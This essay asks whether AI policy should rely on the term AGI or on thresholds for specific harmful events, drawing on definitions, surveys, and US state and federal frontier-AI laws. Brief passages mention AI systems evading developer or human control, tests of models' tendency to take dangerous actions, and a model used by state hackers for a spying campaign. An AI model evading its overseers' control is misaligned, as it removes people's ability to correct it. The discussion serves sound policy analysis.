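# Should AI policy ask whether a system is AGI, or whether it could cause a specific harm?

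## What do "AGI", "capability threshold" and "harmful event" mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies say they intend to build it, and much of the argument about AI policy concerns when it will arrive and what governments should do before then. General-purpose AI is a broader and less disputed term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that draws on more than 100 experts, uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes today's chatbots and coding agents, whether or not anyone would call them AGI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

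Some researchers think lawmakers can avoid the term AGI and ask whether a system could cause a specific kind of harm. For example, when a company has just trained a new model, an official might ask whether it is AGI, or whether it could help a small criminal group shut down a hospital network.

Suppose the model finds flaws in old server software faster than most professionals, writes code to exploit them, and drafts e-mails that could fool a hospital clerk. It also can't keep track of projects longer than a few days and misreads simple diagrams. By most definitions it is not AGI, yet the answer to the hospital question may well be yes. Now suppose the model can do nearly any office job as well as an average professional, but runs only on the company's own servers, where forty employees have access. This model is a decent candidate for AGI, but a criminal group can't use it unless somebody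 steals it or gives them access.

### What people mean by AGI

The briefing *AGI*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, quotes a definition from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The term then caught on among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). Later, as robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs, the term stopped covering physical tasks and came to mean roughly the work a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

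*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI, which fall into about five groups.

One family of definitions is about economic work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". To apply this to the imaginary model, someone would have to decide which jobs count and how much is "most", because the charter doesn't define either. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. TechRadar noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned AGI only in passing when he set out the company's principles in *Our principles* (2026).

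Other definitions compare the system with a human mind. In a 2025 proposal summarised in the RAND study, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with adapted psychometric tests. Such definitions depend heavily on which human is chosen. Surveys of AI researchers often use the typical worker, while some forecasters require a system to equal the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

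A third family of definitions is based on autonomy, the ability to form complex goals and pursue them in many domains without a person specifying the methods. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, for instance, has a separate axis for autonomy.

A fourth group of researchers uses the automation of research as the milestone. In one version, AI does all or nearly all AI research and development, so each system speeds up the development of the next. Under Anthropic's safety policy, stronger safeguards become necessary at this point. Other versions cover science as a whole. FutureHouse, a nonprofit, is trying to build an "AI Scientist" that generates hypotheses, reads the literature and directs experiments.

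The last family of definitions is based on AI's effect on society. Holden Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. METR also lists two cruder measures, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. No laboratory test could show that the imaginary model meets one of these definitions, so the official would have to release it and measure what happened.

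How people define AGI affects how they interpret the news. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians ran the checks the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the result amazing. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) also wrote that it did not mean AGI had arrived, because a human mathematician had to guide the whole process. His objection is about autonomy, and someone who defines AGI by its ability to do research could conclude from the same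 proof that AGI is close.

Generality and level of skill are also separate. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He also writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no test is generally accepted.

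### Jagged capabilities

AI systems have jagged capabilities, meaning a system can be expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Ethan Mollick, who helped coin "jagged frontier" in 2023, asks in *The Shape of AI*, on his newsletter One Useful Thing, how an AI can be superhuman at differential medical diagnosis and still be bad at running a vending machine. Words like "general" and "most" encourage people to think in averages, which describe AI systems unusually poorly.

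Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on this. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average, and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap the result at, say, 3 in either direction so that one extreme score does not dominate the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z was 1.99, around the top 3% of expert humans. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so its z was −1.02, around the bottom 16%. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks, here 1.50. A model would score zero on the index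 if it beat people, or lost to them, by the same margin on every task.

The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out at 0.91, because its visual reasoning had improved more than its mathematics. Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the example only illustrates the method. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that capabilities will probably stay very uneven.

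Evidence from late 2026 fits that view so far. Four days after the Riemann proof, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

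The official can't infer much from this about the risk to hospitals until she knows which tasks an attack requires. A model that miscounts mugs may still be very good at finding software flaws. But if a break-in takes twenty steps, a model that gets each one right 98% of the time, and can't notice or fix its mistakes, will complete all twenty only about two-thirds of the time.

### From the laboratory to the rest of the world

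Some of the confusion about AGI concerns timing. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed the system. Second, in deployment, people build it into widely used products or ways of working. Third, society changes, and the effects begin to appear in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

The gaps between stages can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation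 of labour, which requires companies to adopt the machines, was 2116.

The hospital question also has stages. The hypothetical model can break into a network from the day its training ends, but criminals can't use that ability until they have access to the model. Hospitals' insurance premiums and security budgets might not reflect the change for another year or two.

### The hospital question, term by term

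A capability is something a model can do at some level of skill, such as finding a flaw in the software that lets hospital staff log in from home and writing code that exploits it. People call such abilities dual-use because the hospital's own security team would find them useful too.

A harmful event is an occurrence described specifically enough to show who acts, what they do and how much damage results. "A criminal group of five, with no inside help, locks the records of a twenty-hospital network for a week and causes $100 million of damage" meets this definition, while "AI-enabled cybercrime" is too vague. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish potentially harmful events, such as a successful cyberattack, from the harms themselves, such as deaths or lost money. The chance of an attack is usually easier to estimate than the number of patients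 who would die because an ambulance had to drive to another city. But it is harder to decide what chance of an attack is acceptable without some estimate of those deaths.

Hospitals suffered cyberattacks before the imaginary model existed. The baseline is the risk without the model, given the malware criminals can already rent and the other AI systems they can use. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing the task, compared with those tools.

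Uplift and risk are easy to confuse. In a made-up example, five groups try this attack each year, and each has a 2% chance of success without the model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the model raises each group's chance to 6%, the uplift is only four percentage points per attempt, but the yearly chance of a shutdown rises to about 27%. If the attack now looks easy enough to tempt five more groups, that chance reaches 46%, although the model's capabilities and the uplift per group have not changed.

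The risk of harm depends heavily on the release condition, meaning who can use the model and how. The company might keep the model for internal use, offer it to vetted customers such as security firms, run it as a public service, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The company can refuse requests and close accounts on a public service, but it can't monitor a group that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines.

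### Thresholds and what policy uses them for

A threshold is a line drawn in advance. Three kinds come up repeatedly in AI policy, and they differ in what they measure.

| Threshold | What it measures | A version for the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used to train the model | Any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must undergo cyberattack tests |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | If the model can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network unaided, the company must add safeguards before release |
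| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | The model must not raise the yearly chance of a $100 million hospital shutdown by more than one percentage point |

The EU's AI Act uses the figure in the first row to presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and capabilities as a better one, though a company can measure compute early and even forecast it. A risk threshold addresses the harm itself, but it requires an estimate of the risk, and for AI those estimates are still highly unreliable. In 2024 they advised using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

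Policy uses thresholds in three ways. A threshold can determine who a set of rules covers, as the compute figure does. It can trigger a duty, such as testing a model, telling a regulator or adding safeguards. It can also forbid something outright, such as releasing the model. A single measure can serve more than one of these purposes. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the usual duty is to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

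The consequences of wrongly including a harmless model depend on what the threshold is used for. A threshold that selects models for closer review would give the company some extra testing and paperwork, while one that triggers a ban would deprive hospitals of a tool that might have found security flaws in their own networks.

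## Why ask about a specific event instead of AGI?

An official who sets her threshold at AGI will catch some harmless systems and let some dangerous ones through. People who want to drop AGI from policy have various reasons, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Policy that aims to prevent serious harm should respond to the risk of that harm.
2. The risk depends on particular abilities, and on who can use them.
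3. A system can have those abilities without being AGI, and it can be AGI without having them.

If all this is true, the official should ask what a system could help someone do, and she can leave the definition of AGI to others.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is almost a truism, but it applies to less of policy than it may seem to. A labour ministry planning retraining courses needs to know how many occupations a model can take over more than whether it can lock a hospital's records, and a broad measure of ability might serve that purpose well. Sarma and colleagues think labour and education policy can follow AI's economic effects, because these leave time to watch and adjust. Security policy has to follow capabilities, because a dangerous ability can do damage before many people use it. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still base education policy on whether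 a system is AGI.

Anthropic's release of one model in two forms in September 2026 illustrates the second premise. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general release with extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. If AGI is a property of the underlying model, either both forms are AGI or neither is, even though they pose different risks to a hospital.

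Anthropic had already restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic reasoned that abilities which are dangerous in the wrong hands are also invaluable for repairing software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a primary motive for the restriction was the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attack code and chain the pieces into a complete attack. This ability was reason enough to limit access, whether or not the model was AGI.

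But ability and access aren't enough to cause an event. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in June 2026 that sceptics of the alarm about Mythos could point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and launched without a catastrophe. A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence, since criminals take time to adopt new tools and any safeguards on GPT-5.5 may have worked. But a hospital shutdown also requires a motivated group and a hospital with weak defences, which benchmark scores don't measure.

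The third premise makes two claims, which need separate arguments. One is that a dangerous system needn't be AGI. A model that can only design viral proteins could be dangerous, but it wouldn't be AGI because it couldn't do other tasks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes an anonymous expert's comment that specialised AI, and biology models in particular, would pose "massive" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if they advance. This is one person's opinion, but the premise only requires that such a system be possible.

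In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, a general-purpose model, in a spying campaign against roughly thirty targets. According to Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. GPT-5, a rival model from the same year, scored 57% on the psychometric measure of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. The targets' security teams faced the same attack regardless of how Claude would have scored on that measure.

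A system might also be AGI but lack the dangerous abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and "machine unlearning" as a set of methods for suppressing a model's abilities in chosen high-risk domains. If unlearning worked well, a company could build a system that does nearly all office work but answers virology questions no better than a bright teenager. That system would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires only that it can do most economically valuable work. The case is partly hypothetical for now, because methods for avoiding hazardous abilities aren't always reliable.

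Under the strictest definitions, an AGI would necessarily have the dangerous abilities. A system that equals the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task also equals the best virologists and hackers, because their work is cognitive too. But a threshold this strict makes a poor alarm, because a system could reach expert level at hacking years before it reaches expert level at everything else. A loose definition would trigger the alarm too early. Toner points out that the original ChatGPT was already "general" in a meaningful way in November 2022. An alarm at that point would have been no use to a hospital. A useful AGI threshold would need a definition between these two, and there may not be a good one because AI capabilities are so uneven.

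### What to put in its place

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the case most directly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Wang now leads AI at Meta, so the argument comes from within the industry. They want policy decisions to depend on three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They argue that AI systems don't gain all abilities at the same time. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry". A system might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. If the definition of AGI includes folding clothes, that system could threaten national security without ever counting as AGI.

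The list has practical consequences. When users can reach a model only through a controlled interface, Hendrycks and colleagues would let vetted business customers, but not unvetted consumers, use its dual-use biology skills. They consider it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. They also suggest testing whether amateurs in a sandbox can make powerful biological or cyber weapons with a model's help. This test is close to a question about a specific event because it includes an actor and an act, though it lacks a scale of damage.

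Automated AI research is an unusual item to list with hacking and virology, because an AI system doesn't hurt anyone by designing a better training run. Hendrycks and colleagues include it because it could start what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can add safeguards. They also keep the word "superintelligence", for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, because they find it less vague than AGI.

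Even a precise definition of AGI doesn't answer the hospital question. Later in 2025, Hendrycks led a proposal that measures AGI as a percentage. Models fell short on that measure in foundational areas including long-term memory, but a hacker can partly make up for a model's poor memory by keeping notes for it.

Toner, writing in 2026, is less critical of the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful in the early 2000s because every real system fell far short of any definition, so people could use "AGI" to mean something much more capable than a spam filter. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while other serious people said it was a decade or more away.

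Toner advises naming the milestone that would change things and explaining why. Her examples are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy or chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration. These milestones include more than harmful events. An AI system could become self-sufficient without hurting anyone, for example, but Toner lists self-sufficiency because such a system could do without people. An official who followed her advice would still have to work out what harm might follow from each milestone, how likely it was and who could prevent it.

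She thinks "superintelligence" works as a rough direction because it is still far enough away, though that may not last. She also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that people interpret phrases like "virtually all" in very different ways.

Sarma and colleagues make the broadest claim about timing: "Dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition." The word "may" is important because, under the loosest definitions, AGI came before dangerous capabilities. They suggest that governments agree in advance on observable signs that would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Both signs describe general progress in AI rather than a particular harm, but an official could check them without a theory of intelligence.

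### Making decisions with a vague word

Some evidence suggests that the choice of definition changes the advice governments get. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a crisis. They first received intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold it called AGI.

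In exercises that Sarma and colleagues date to 2024, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would cut short the government's usual procedures. Sarma and colleagues describe the differences in advice as dramatic.

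These results are qualitative, and the participants used their own definitions. Someone who already feared China may have favoured the more alarming definition, so the exercise can't show how much of the disagreement the definitions caused. It does show that two advisers can give opposite advice about the same crisis partly because they understand one word in the briefing differently.

A different RAND exercise began with a harmful event: the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which leads to a global pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a separate report with the same main title as the earlier one, describes ten sessions of the exercise with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject-matter experts. In such a crisis, the decision whether to order vaccines doesn't depend on whether the model that produced the virus was AGI.

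Surveys show how much forecasts can differ between definitions. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. The previous year's medians were 2060 and 2164, so the two forecasts moved 13 and 48 years earlier within a year. None of these dates is a sound basis for planning now. But a minister told only that "experts expect it around the middle of the century" would need to know which milestone they meant.

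In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object to the term "AGI" on political grounds. They call it a vague signifier that helps technology leaders avoid accountability while taking in billions of dollars of private and public money. In their view, promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a large American project to build AI infrastructure, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. If a company promises AGI in three years without defining the term, it can declare success or move the date, and no outsider can prove it wrong.

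Hanna and Bender's complaint about accountability doesn't depend on their outdated description of chatbots as programs that are proficient at one thing, predicting words. They may not welcome a list of catastrophic events either. They treat the fear that a superintelligent machine will wipe people out as part of the same myth as the promise of endless abundance, and they want attention on existing social problems.

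Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about research in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal, and "generality debt", the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. Their advice is about what researchers should aim for, not when governments should act, but a law that used the term AGI without defining it would put off a decision in a similar way. A regulator would eventually have to settle the definition, probably during a dispute with a company.

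### Capability and power

In 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning, and several prominent commentators called it AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with an essay arguing that AGI is not a milestone. They write that if a company declares it has built AGI, nobody has a reason to do anything differently.

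They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project was working towards an explosion, which everyone could observe, and the bomb affected the world almost at once. In their view, AGI has neither feature.

AGI is hard to observe because of how people define it. Some definitions, such as OpenAI's, depend on a system's impact, which no laboratory test can measure. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions depend on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe these well, and engineers have built systems that lack them but still pass behavioural tests such as the Turing test. Most definitions depend on benchmark results, which encourages companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks but may not be useful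 for much else.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, because companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to write new rules. Workers will also move to tasks that machines haven't taken over yet. They don't expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the others either, because the field has hundreds of thousands of technologists and their knowledge spreads quickly across borders. A lead of a few months would also give little advantage if adoption takes decades.

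The essay's distinction between capability and power is the part most relevant to the official's problem. Capability is how well a system can solve specified tasks. Power is the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor find both in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, while taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI development has no critical point after which people can't stay in control. They expect business incentives, with regulation where necessary, to keep companies from deploying AI without adequate oversight.

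All of this supports the official's decision to ignore AGI, but it is also a problem for anyone who would replace AGI with a short list of capabilities. If harm depends on power, a test of hacking skill is incomplete for the same reason that a test for AGI is. Suppose the imaginary model from the hospital case breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network. In a real attack, it might disrupt a hospital with good offline backups for a day and one without them for a month. The official has to consider the model, the attackers and the hospital together to describe the event properly.

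People who agree about AGI can also disagree about what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise nonproliferation, which means keeping AI chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists and rogue states. In their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to prioritise resilience, because they think nonproliferation concentrates power and creates dangerous single points of failure. The two positions partly overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues see nonproliferation partly as a way to buy time for resilience. Asking about a hospital shutdown allows policymakers to consider both policies, because a shutdown becomes less likely if fewer criminals can get the model or if more hospitals keep good backups.

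The distinction between capability and power is less reassuring about misuse than about accidents, because some of the people who choose how much power to give an AI system are criminals. Criminals who download a model's weights can connect the model to the internet, give it stolen passwords and leave it running all night. They can turn its capability into power about as quickly as they can set up a server, however careful everyone else is.

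Narayanan and Kapoor also allow that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train ever more capable successors. They want early-warning systems for it, and they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Toner also singles out automated AI research as something to watch, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, although they all disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about a great deal.

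In some of the events that worry governments, the AI system itself is the actor. Capability tests give officials even less information about these events. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates capabilities, meaning what a system can do under ideal conditions, from propensities, meaning what it tends to do in real use. It found no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control, or at what level they become dangerous. It recommends limiting a system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer, to what the task strictly requires. A company can do that before researchers agree on which capabilities are dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that assessors would also need to know the system's propensities to judge how likely such an event is. The science of measuring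 propensities is still young.

### AGI as a proxy for many dangers

The best objection to asking about specific events is that nobody can test for every possible disaster, whereas a general threshold like AGI might cover many of them at once, including some that nobody has thought of. This would work if AGI arrived at roughly the same time as the abilities that cause these disasters, even if AGI itself didn't cause them.

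There is decent statistical support for the idea that abilities rise together. Researchers use factor analysis to check whether a few underlying abilities can explain scores on many benchmarks. In the simplest version:

score on a benchmark = (loading × general ability) + whatever is specific to that benchmark

A benchmark's loading measures how strongly general ability affects it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor loaded heavily on every benchmark they used. They named it "artificial general ability", after the general factor in human intelligence testing, but they needed a second factor, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge, to get an acceptable fit.

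Mythos Preview is also good evidence for the proxy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Its score also jumped on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. An official who had watched only that index would have had good reason to order a hacking test.

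However, the useful signal here was that a general index moved faster than usual. Whether Mythos Preview was AGI would have been a separate and probably long argument. So the example supports watching a general index, but gives much less support to waiting for AGI. Even if hacking ability rose exactly in line with general ability, the official would still need to know the level at which hacking becomes dangerous, which could be far below AGI.

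How well a general score predicts a particular danger depends on how closely the two are correlated. If two measures have a correlation of r across models, knowing one leaves √(1 − r²) of the spread in the other unexplained. As an illustration, a correlation of 0.9 would leave 44% of the spread, so a general score would narrow down a model's hacking ability quite well. A correlation of 0.1 would leave 99.5%, so the score would barely narrow it down.

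The second figure comes from *PropensityBench* (2025), which compared models' ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, with how safely they behaved in tests of their tendency to take dangerous actions. The correlation was about 0.10. A general score is therefore nearly useless for predicting harms that depend on what a model tends to do, and a more capable model could be safer or more dangerous than the one before it.

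The proxy works best for models that companies have trained broadly and in similar ways, and for dangers that draw on widely shared skills such as coding and planning. It works less well when a model's capabilities are uneven, even within a single field. Mythos Preview was alarmingly good at attacking software, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that it couldn't complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer network along the way, though.

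Companies can also deliberately break the correlation between a model's general score and how dangerous it is. If a company uses unlearning to remove virology knowledge from a model, the model will become less dangerous, but its general score will barely change. Training a model on dangerous biology and little else will make it more dangerous even though its general score stays low. The official could reasonably use a general index to decide which models to test first for the hospital attack, but she would need another way to select specialised models for testing.

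## How do laws and companies define the harmful events?

The official has to decide which models to test and which event to test for. American lawmakers have mostly separated these two decisions as well. The state laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the main federal bill, cover models based on the amount of computing used to train them, and base the developers' duties on a description of a catastrophe. None of them uses AGI as a test, unlike the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets a general level of ability.

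### The parts of an event

The hospital attack already has an actor (five criminals), an act (locking a network's records) and a scale ($100 million of damage). A full description also needs a time window (such as the next year), the model's causal contribution, and a comparison with what the same people could do without the model.

Leaving out any of these can change the answer. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, it is about 40% over fifty years, so "could this happen?" means little without a time period. The model might have found the flaw and written the code to exploit it, or only corrected the spelling in one e-mail. And if the criminals could have done the same damage with rented malware, keeping the model from them wouldn't have protected the hospitals.

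### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

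- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally targeted "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. In January, the New York State Senate (2026) printed an amending bill that replaced this definition with California's, nearly word for word. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

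The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, uses the same definition. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the main duties do not start until 2028.

California also changed its threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The change probably makes little difference to testing, because no test can distinguish a model that might help kill 60 people from one that might help kill 110. It matters more after an incident, when the number of victims is known.

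The hospital attack causes $100 million in damage, a tenth of what the definition requires, so it could qualify only by killing or seriously injuring more than 50 patients. Even then it might not, because the weapons clause doesn't mention cyber weapons, and the cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Five criminals who choose the target, read the model's reports and tell it what to do next are arguably overseeing it. So under these laws, a model that helps a gang make nerve gas can pose a catastrophic risk, but one that helps the same gang hack a hospital may not, however many patients die.

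It will be hard to settle how much oversight is "meaningful". In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude did most of the work, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the hackers' share amounted to meaningful oversight.

The definition also doesn't specify which human attacker receives the help. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, so the clause could cover both a model that can speed up a state weapons programme and one that can guide a chemistry student, though these are very different problems. The definition also doesn't set a time window or a probability. A health minister might consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic material even if the company selling the model did not.

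The laws are more careful in accounting for what people could do without the model. They exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion covers only information, so it is a limited defence for a model that works out why someone's bacterial culture keeps dying and suggests what to change. The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, but their definitions don't explain how much contribution is material.

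These definitions lead to fairly mild duties. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds when a model reaches them. The states define catastrophic risk, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

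### The FRONTIER Act and the meaning of "imminent"

A federal version would give the definition much more force. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. The frontier provisions returned in July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As of December 2026, it is still a bill, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

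The bill keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the three kinds of conduct, but adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause. Help for the hospital attackers could therefore count even if they supervised every step. The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". Expert-level advice would no longer count if it was widely available, but less expert advice might count if nobody could get it elsewhere. A developer could also argue that help is publicly available once a rival has released a model that provides it, although the bill's separate exclusion for public information does not accept other foundation models as a source.

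The bill's definition of property excludes drops in the value of shares. If a hospital company's stock lost $2 billion in value after an attack, that loss wouldn't count towards the $1 billion.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could follow a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

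The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels of access, so a hospital's security team might keep using a model after the public lost access to it. The power also covers development and internal use, so the other imaginary model, which only forty employees can use, wouldn't be exempt just because the company hadn't released it.

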